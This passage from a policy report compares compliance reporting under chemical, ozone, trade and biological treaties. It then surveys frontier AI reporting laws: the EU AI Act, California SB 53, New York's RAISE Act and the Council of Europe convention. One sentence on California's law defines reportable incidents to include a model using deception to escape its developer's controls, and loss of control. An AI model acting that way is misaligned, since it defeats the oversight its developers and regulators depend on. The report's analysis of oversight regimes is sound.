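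Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, found that the gas's concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although changes in air circulation might explain up to half of that rise. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Leaks from old equipment did not seem to explain the increase, so the researchers suspected unreported new production.

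*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, then traced much of the rise to eastern China. The researchers used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations rose when the wind carried in polluted air. They estimated where the gas had come from with the help of computer models of the wind. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. The rest remained unexplained, partly because many regions had no suitable station nearby.

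The measurements could identify a region, but not a factory or who in the government knew about it. In 2018, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, said they used CFC-11. Local officials may have known more, but a ministry that added up licensed producers' returns could have reported zero production in good faith, because illegal factories were unlikely to file returns.

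China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the east of the country had fallen back to their pre-2013 level, according to Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China*. This is among the strongest examples of independent evidence correcting a reporting failure. Such evidence was effective here because CFC-11 has no significant natural source, stays in the air for decades and travels across borders. Few activities that governments report leave such a clear trace abroad.

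### Chemicals outside the lists

A report that is true and complete under the rules can also omit something dangerous that the rules do not require a government to report. This was a problem for more than two decades with Novichok agents, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. But in 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they did not have enough information to comment on the agents.

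The Chemical Weapons Convention had always banned the use of Novichok agents as weapons, and a state that held them for that purpose had to declare them. But routine declarations of laboratories and factories depend largely on the convention's schedules of chemicals, which did not include these agents. A laboratory that made 200 grams of a Novichok agent for research into protection against it had no Schedule 1 production to declare, although it would have had to declare 200 grams of sarin.

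In 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was attacked in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russian operatives for the attack, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. The members closed much of this gap the following year by adding new entries to the schedules, and the additions took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, and the OPCW found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list itself. Britain now considers it highly likely that another unlisted poison, epibatidine, killed Navalny in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Russia denies responsibility for these poisonings.

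A longer list would help, but chemists can alter a molecule faster than 193 governments can agree to amend the list. Listing a family of related molecules covers more variants, but it may bring harmless substances under the rules. Governments may also hesitate to publish the structure of a poison that few people know how to make.

Inspectors don't routinely check what states declare about riot control agents, which leaves a different gap. Police may use tear gas to disperse a crowd, but the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW's secretariat sent three missions to Ukraine and published their reports between November 2024 and June 2025. Each time, two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front line.

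The missions' task was to identify the chemical, not to determine who had used it. Russia and Ukraine have each accused the other of using riot control agents. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national investigation, and Britain said the investigation's conclusions showed Russian forces using these agents on the battlefield. Britain also called for the OPCW to independently identify those responsible. A declaration would do little to identify them, because a state can truthfully report that its police hold CS and then send some CS grenades to the front.

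### Intent

Chlorine is even harder to regulate through declarations. It is not on any schedule, and waterworks worldwide use it to disinfect drinking water. In its July 2020 decision, the Executive Council told Syria to declare any chlorine it did not intend for permitted purposes, so whether Syria had to declare a cylinder depended on the planned use of that cylinder.

Sometimes a plan to use a chemical as a weapon becomes clear only when someone carries it out. In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 people the investigators could name and affected dozens more. An analysis of the cylinder's contents before the attack would have found only an ordinary industrial gas.

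Inspectors can sometimes infer intent from equipment, quantities, secrecy or the people involved. For example, a chlorine cylinder is harder to explain at a military airbase than at a waterworks, and an empty bomb built to carry sarin has few peaceful uses. Such inferences are weakest for materials with many lawful uses, which are also the materials that governments report most often.

A government's intentions can also change after it files an accurate report. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered a crash programme to build a bomb from the research reactor fuel they had declared to the IAEA. In November, while Iraqi engineers were preparing to extract the uranium, IAEA inspectors checked the fuel and correctly found that none was missing. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and inspectors learned the full story only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein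 Kamel defected.

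## Why governments report, delay or stay silent

Few missing reports conceal anything as serious as Syria's bombs. Tonga, Malawi and Saint Kitts and Nevis owe the WTO subsidy notifications, but their subsidies can have little effect on world trade. A government may fail to report because its officials can't assemble the information, because rivals could use the report against it, because disclosure would weaken its defences, or because it faces no consequences for staying silent.

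These explanations predict different patterns of reporting. If officials lack capacity, poor countries should fail to report most often, and help should get some of them reporting again. If governments mainly fear their rivals, the big exporters should fail to report most often instead. Security concerns should discourage reporting on weapons but hardly affect reporting on farm subsidies. If only penalties make governments report, almost none should file voluntary reports.

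### Lack of administrative capacity

To notify a subsidy, an official often has to collect figures from several ministries and regional governments, as IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist* points out. Even a report that there are no subsidies to notify (a "nil notification") is reliable only if someone has asked all of them.

Officials who report under the Biological Weapons Convention describe similar difficulties. The treaty's small support unit polled about 60 of them at a workshop in late 2024, and its head, Daniel Feakes, presented the answers at a United Nations meeting (2025). A third spent more than two weeks on each report, and 42 per cent had done the job for only one or two years. About half wanted guidance or substantial help. Governments also told the unit that the responsible official often had no legal authority to demand information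 from other ministries. Training can't solve this, because only the official's own government can grant that authority.

The WTO's secretariat helps officials from developing countries identify notifiable programmes, gather the figures and draft the notification. It invited 33 members to a new round starting on 10 November 2026, but only nine had said they would take part by 30 October, according to the WTO. The low uptake suggests that a lack of capacity may not be the main obstacle to reporting.

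However, the rules in the WTO's course description make nine out of 33 look less bad. The secretariat invited the least developed countries that had missed the 2025 cycle and other developing members that had filed nothing for at least four cycles. It left out governments that had taken part in 2023 or 2024, so those that most wanted help had probably already received it. To fill two places, each government also had to nominate four officials from its capital who work directly on these notifications, and commit them to a programme of about six months. A trade ministry with one such official would struggle to qualify. The programme has only 30 places, so two officials from each of the nine governments would fill more than half of them.

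The low uptake therefore shows only that an offer of help on these terms does not reach most of the members furthest behind, not that the other 24 governments are unwilling to notify.

Poverty can't be the whole explanation either, because the 33 include Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These governments could afford the staff but may not have assigned anyone to the task. Kuwait also filed its chemical declaration for 2024 almost a year late, so its problem might be weak reporting in general more than a wish to hide subsidies.

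A better test would compare how many of the nine file by the next deadline, in June 2027, with how many of the 24 do. That comparison would still be imperfect, because governments that accept help may already be more willing to file.

### Voluntary reports on biological activities

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports known as confidence-building measures. Six forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publication, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Reports on the previous year are due on 15 April. Feakes told members that the reports are not declarations and were not designed to assess compliance.

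Skipping a report does not breach the biological weapons treaty, yet participation has grown. Members submitted 106 reports for the 2023 round and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By mid-August 2025 the support unit had received 102, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. The treaty had 190 members by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, so around 60 per cent now report, compared with the 44 per cent of WTO members who have met that body's binding duty for 2025.

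| | 2020 | By mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members that had never reported | 62 | 35 |
| Reports that arrived by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Members reporting for the first time that year | 1 | 9 |

Help from the support unit probably contributed to this. Between 2022 and August 2025, the unit held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The new electronic reporting platform it opened in March 2024 may also have contributed. Members have also been negotiating since 2023 over how to strengthen the treaty, which gives them a reason to look cooperative.

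Bhutan told negotiators in August 2025 that the main obstacle to reporting was a lack of resources, not of political will, and other delegations agreed, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Governments have an interest in blaming resources, but 27 countries that had never reported before 2020 have since done so without any threat of punishment. This suggests that unwillingness was not the main obstacle for at least some of them.

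The totals show little about what the reports contain. Japan has promoted a "step-by-step" approach, in which a government starts by submitting only the forms it has information for, so some of the new reports may be far from complete. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, also raise concerns about completeness and accuracy, and point out that few people analyse the reports. The Soviet Union filed such reports while running its secret biological weapons programme.

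### Fear of giving evidence to rivals

Fear of helping a competitor's lawyers does not seem to be what keeps governments silent. The largest exporters would have the most reason to fear this, yet China, the EU, Japan and South Korea have all filed their 2025 notifications. Most of the 33 members invited to the workshop export little that anyone would want to challenge.

Fear of a dispute is a better explanation than a shortage of civil servants for what large exporters leave out, including the gaps that the United States exposed in China's and India's subsidy notifications. Some of the omissions may reflect honest disagreement about what counts as a subsidy, but a government that expects a dispute has a reason to leave out every doubtful programme.

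Complete silence also carries some legal risk, because failing to make a required notification can itself become part of a legal challenge, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *What happens when countries fail to notify new trade measures*. A large trader may therefore be safest submitting a notification with little detail, which still counts but gives rivals little useful information.

### The security cost of disclosure

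Military information can be much more dangerous to disclose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring intrusive enough to detect cheating may expose so much else that a state can't safely accept it. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can use the savings to reward the other for not arming.

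The deal holds only if the state that might arm expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is

[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the cheating state would lose if the deal ended, *G* is what it would gain from new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. A successful effort also ends the deal, because the new weapons then become known.

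More valuable weapons require closer monitoring. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitoring must then have at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting the effort if the weapons are worth 40, and at least a 44 per cent chance if they are worth 60.

But there is also a maximum level of access, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If the maximum is 30 per cent in the example, the two states can agree in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman show that without this upper limit, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

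They find the problem in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had good reason to obstruct inspections even if it had no weapons to hide.

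Coe and Vaynman note that written reports carry a similar risk, because a reader can infer things the author did not mean to disclose. In the early 1930s, Britain's navy opposed inspections partly because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. An honest report of those stocks would have shown potential enemies the same shortage.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the risk of exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. States can also give their information to an international body that discloses only whether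 they comply. But they have to trust it to keep their secrets, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

Better technology doesn't necessarily make openness safer. Coe and Vaynman suggest that spy satellites made some Cold War agreements possible by letting each side count missiles without entering the other's territory. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve espionage as well as monitoring, which may make openness more dangerous.

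The theory rests on historical cases that its authors selected, and it explains why states never sign a treaty better than why a state that has signed leaves a form blank. It can't explain the missing subsidy notifications, since reporting a payment to cotton farmers reveals no military weakness. It also doesn't easily explain why governments restricted 65 per cent of the biological reports they had submitted by August 2025. All member governments, including rivals, can read the restricted reports, so the restriction only keeps out the public and the few states outside the treaty.

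### The absence of a penalty

The WTO has no automatic penalty for failing to notify, which may explain why small obstacles have such a large effect. An official with two urgent tasks and an overdue notification will probably leave the notification for another week, and in some countries this has gone on for decades. The lack of a penalty can't explain why some members file and others don't, because it applies to all of them.

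Governments may also doubt that anyone will read their reports. In the support unit's poll, 29 per cent of the officials who prepare biological reports said they never looked at other countries' reports, another 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent read them regularly. An official who thinks that nobody will read a report has little reason to finish it on time or check it carefully. But 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports collectively, which would at least give the reports an audience.

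Several governments want to make the biological reports mandatory, partly to settle a long argument over whether members are already politically obliged to submit them. The negotiators decide by consensus, and at their August 2026 session they were still arguing about how to handle proposals to change the reports, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They scheduled their last session for December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. A legal duty would make failure to report a breach, but the WTO's experience suggests many governments still wouldn't report.

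Penalties don't always work either. Syria did not correct its declaration after losing its voting rights at the OPCW. Penalties might have more effect on a government that values its standing and has merely neglected to file its reports.

### Whether reporting changes conduct

Governments might take reporting more seriously if it had visible effects at home. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons have studied this using governments' reports under the UN Convention against Torture. A committee of ten independent experts reads each report, questions the government's delegation in public and publishes recommendations. Campaign groups often send the committee "shadow reports" that contradict the official one.

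*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), by Creamer and Simmons, uses statistical models to compare governments' reporting records with estimates of how widespread torture was. Governments that went through the process repeatedly tended to have less torture afterwards. In a 2018 study of the convention on discrimination against women, they found a similar association between repeated reviews and women's rights.

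Their article *The Proof Is in the Process* examines how reporting could have such effects. Officials may come to accept the treaty's standards through repeated discussion with the experts. Ministries may learn about problems and improve their data while preparing the report. Campaigners, journalists and members of parliament can use the review to press for change, and the committee's recommendations can clarify what the law requires. Creamer and Simmons document examples of each from different treaties and countries.

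None of this proves that reporting reduced torture, because governments that already intend to reform may also be more willing to report. Researchers can control statistically for differences such as wealth or democracy, but a sincere intention to reform is much harder to measure. Torture is also hard to measure, and researchers usually estimate it from accounts by foreign governments and human rights groups, which depend on what outsiders can find out. The examples show that campaigners and legislators use the reviews, but not how much torture would have occurred without the reviews.

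The findings may also not apply to other treaties. Torture victims, lawyers and campaigners can use a public review, whereas the details of a chemical declaration are often confidential and few voters would recognise the names of the precursors. Benefits within the government are the most likely to apply elsewhere. For example, CBW Events notes that compiling a biological report brings together ministries that don't normally discuss the treaty with each other, and can reveal relevant activities the government had overlooked.

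### Remedies

Help with reporting is the easiest remedy for governments to agree on, since nobody loses by it. Experience under the biological treaty suggests that help can bring in new reporters, especially when it covers the first report, which Feakes described as the hardest. The WTO's chair also plans a webinar in early 2027 on using artificial intelligence to prepare notifications. Such tools could help an official fill in the form, but they can't obtain figures that a finance ministry refuses to share, and help of any kind is no use when a government prefers not to report.

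Public lists of missing reports take little effort to produce and show which governments have failed to report. The WTO's secretariat updates its list of submission rates twice a year, yet the rates have fallen. They might have fallen further without the list, but publicity alone has clearly not been enough. A list works only if someone with influence over the government cares, and voters in Tonga and exporters elsewhere are unlikely to worry about Tonga's missing notification.

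In 2019 the United States and several other members proposed "administrative measures" against WTO members that fell behind on their notifications. Versions of the proposal would have barred their officials from chairing WTO bodies and increased their contributions to the budget. Developing countries that had difficulty notifying could tell the WTO and ask for help. According to IISD, the African Group, Cuba and India objected that many governments lacked the capacity to comply, and that rich countries had not met all their own transparency obligations. The members did not reach consensus. In 2020 the United States proposed a milder rule that would have governments answer written questions about subsidies within 60 days and follow-up questions within 30, but the rules still set no deadline for answers.

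The objection that some governments lack the capacity to report is strong against automatic penalties, because these would fall hardest on the governments with the fewest staff. It is weaker if a government can avoid the penalty by asking for help. Such a rule would also separate governments that can't report from those that won't, because those that can't would have a reason to come forward. The remaining obstacle is that the WTO normally decides by consensus, so members that expect to be penalized can block the rule.

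Another approach is to make a benefit depend on reporting. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had an extra ten years to phase out CFCs, and a fund financed by richer countries pays for much of the work. In 1994 the parties decided that a developing country could lose this special treatment if it did not report its baseline data within a year of the fund approving its national programme and support for its ozone office. The country could ask for more time and help. The fund paid for the staff who compiled the reports and gave their governments a reason to send them. In recent years nearly all of the 198 parties have reported.

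The WTO has tried something similar on a small scale. Until 2015 it let a group of small developing economies, including Belize, Grenada, Jamaica and Panama, keep certain export subsidies they would otherwise have had to end, on condition that they reported on them every year. All four were among the 33 members invited to the 2026 workshop, which means they had since gone at least four cycles without a subsidy notification. They may have had fewer subsidies to report after the exemption ended, but they still owed the WTO a nil notification if they had none. Their later silence suggests they could report when something they valued depended on it.

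Conditional benefits require money or concessions, and they don't influence a government that doesn't want them. They also reward filing a report more than filing an accurate one. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country's required cuts are a percentage of its baseline, so exaggerating the baseline would let it keep using more ozone-depleting gases. The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China also didn't show up in the reports filed under the protocol.

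## Reporting duties that already apply to frontier AI

No treaty requires governments to declare AI models the way the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to declare thiodiglycol plants. But some companies already have to report facts about their most powerful models to EU and California authorities, and a New York reporting law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An AI treaty would depend on such laws, as the Convention does, because companies hold the information that governments would have to report.

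### How lawmakers define frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it by comparison with today's most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. A company's lawyer needs a firmer test, and most lawmakers have chosen one based on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models.

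A developer makes a model in a training run, a computation that can last for months. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. Software feeds it data and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve its predictions. The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total measures the size of the run. For a model that learns from text, a common approximation is

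training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these process the token, and about four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about 104 days to complete the example. Researchers often express the total performance of a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

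The two most important thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the American state laws, so the example falls under the first but not the second. That difference may not last long, because the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including some no longer near the frontier. It can also miss a capable model if the developer finds a way to train it with less compute.

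### The EU's AI Act

According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company, which the Act calls the provider, reports to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. National governments have no role in this part of the system.

If a model's training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the threshold has been or will be met, which could be much less than a chemical company puts in its yearly return.

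In the example, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on about day 29, but the company will usually have to notify earlier. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 112*, a passage in the Act's preamble, points out that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. A company that has booked 10,000 chips for 104 days would almost certainly know before day 29 that the run will pass the threshold.

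The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results, number of users and the tools it can operate. This partly makes up for the weaknesses of a compute threshold, although the Commission has to know about the model first.

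The largest gap is models that a company keeps to itself. The Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that plans to release a large model must give notice before or during training, but a company that trains an equally large model only for its own researchers may not have to, even if that model is the most capable in the world. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

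After the first notification, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which includes the compute, time and energy used in training. An AI treaty might require these figures, among others, but providers have to give the documentation to the AI Office only on request.

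### How the Commission checks

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

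The European Commission's powers to test models go further than anything the WTO's secretariat can do. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision requesting access can cover a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produced) and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging so that it can't see which tests the evaluators ran.

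The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how a company trained it. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters, but the formula for compute also needs the number of training tokens, which can't be read directly from the weights. The Commission would probably depend on the company's records for that number.

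The EU's AI regulator first used its new powers in August 2026. It required leading developers to provide information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, a few weeks after AI models were involved in several hacking incidents, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests went to more than 30 companies. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that these included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The regulator is therefore collecting safety information from American and Chinese developers, which no international body has the power to do.

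The Commission mainly uses requests to check whether a company's statements are correct. It is harder to check whether every model has been reported, as it is with chemical plants, because a company with no model above the threshold doesn't have to say so. If the Commission finds a model that a company should have reported, it can designate that model as having systemic risk. It also has to publish a list of all models with systemic risk, which competitors and researchers can check for missing models.

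Employees can also help the Commission learn of unreported training runs. Of its three complaint channels, only the one for whistleblowers allows anonymity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. That channel is open to people with a professional connection to the provider, who are the most likely to know about such a run.

### Reporting in the United States and China

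The United States had a reporting duty before the EU's took effect. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at peak performance) to report its location and total capacity. This duty was closer to a chemical plant declaration than anything in the AI Act is, because it applied to a physical site whether or not the owner ever released a model. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20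 January 2025.

California has since filled part of the gap with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

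The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers and only copied some files might not meet any of these conditions.

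Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. California therefore receives some information about unreleased models, which the EU's rules largely leave out. But these summaries need not include the compute, the chips or the location of the data centre. The state has no inspectors to check the reports. It protects employees who report dangers, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

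New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

Recent US federal steps on AI incident reporting have been voluntary. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, including reporting, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A week earlier, the White House had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately.

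Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public-facing generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator. The requirement depends mainly on a service's ability to influence public opinion, so a large training run doesn't trigger it by itself.

### Agreements between governments

The closest thing to a treaty reporting duty for frontier AI is in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Article 24 of the convention requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that (Council of Europe, 2024).

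The convention is not in force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU's ratification doesn't count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 member states had signed separately.

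Once three months have passed since the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, and the first reports would not have been due until early 2029.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new laws, whereas signing takes little effort and improves a government's reputation. Governments may also be wary of the conference, which would monitor how they apply the convention and could gradually develop common expectations. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation applies, because a government that dislikes being monitored can attribute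 the delay to its parliament's timetable.

Even if the convention enters into force, its reports would provide little information about frontier AI. They must describe what a government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. They don't have to list models, training runs or data centres. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties leave out activities that protect national security, and mostly doesn't apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use. The conference will decide the format of the reports, so it could ask for more detail, but only about the measures governments have taken.

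Article 25 is broader in one respect, because it requires parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. But they need only do so "as appropriate", which leaves each government to decide what to send.

China is also absent. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) lists the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations, and China isn't one of them. It could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

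The Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary for companies. It grew out of a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management.

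About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Because they all answered the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than their own publications. But most of the answers describe policies, and the OECD does not audit them. Participation is voluntary for companies, and governments do not report on themselves.

The United Nations has no reporting system for AI either. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes a yearly report from existing research, and governments, companies and others exchange views at the Dialogue. Neither can require a government or company to supply data, and both are limited to non-military AI. A government could announce its largest training runs at the Dialogue, but nobody there would be responsible for checking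 the figures.

### The missing link to an international body

| Duty | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: new models | Provider to the European Commission | More than 10^25 FLOP, for a model meant for the EU market | Two weeks | The Commission can demand documents, test the model and impose fines |
| EU AI Act: incidents | Provider to the European Commission | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | As above |
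| California: incidents | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident with a model above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in danger | No inspections; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California: internal use | Large developer to the same office | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule the developer sets | As above |
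| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Developer to the Department of Financial Services | Safety incident with a model above 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| Council of Europe convention, not in force | Government to the other parties | Joining the convention | Two years, then periodically | The other parties can discuss the report; no inspections |
| Hiroshima framework, voluntary | Company to the OECD | The company's decision to take part | None that binds | Nobody; the public can read the answers |

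Every binding duty in force or about to take effect requires companies to report to a public authority, but none of these laws obliges the authority to send the information to an international body. Governments have begun to collect some data on AI without any duty to declare it, whereas for chemical weapons the treaty duty came first and national laws followed.

Governments may share some of the information that AI companies report to them. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that protects it. California's law lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. Neither provision requires sharing or mentions an international secretariat. From 2027, California must also publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies'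 identities removed, which foreign governments can read.

The EU has a partial exception. When a high-risk AI product, such as recruitment software, causes a serious incident, the Act requires the national authority that receives the report to notify the Commission. Here a government does report to a body above it, but the duty covers products in use, not the training of frontier models, and applies only within the EU. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would not fill the gap either, because it is for incidents, not regular reports on AI development.

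Governments also lack some of the data a treaty would need. The EU collects yearly figures on energy use from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, but these don't show which centres train AI. Since Biden's order ended, the US federal government has had no general rule requiring owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. If the United States joined a treaty that required this information, it would first need a new national law to collect it, because the reports California requires don't have to include it.

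## What states could declare about frontier AI

A treaty would first have to specify what states must declare about frontier AI, in what unit and over what period, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with tonnes of thiodiglycol per year. States could plausibly declare five things: chips, data centres, training runs, finished models with their test results, and the use of AI to do AI research. Companies hold nearly all of this data, which becomes harder to define and more sensitive roughly in the order listed.

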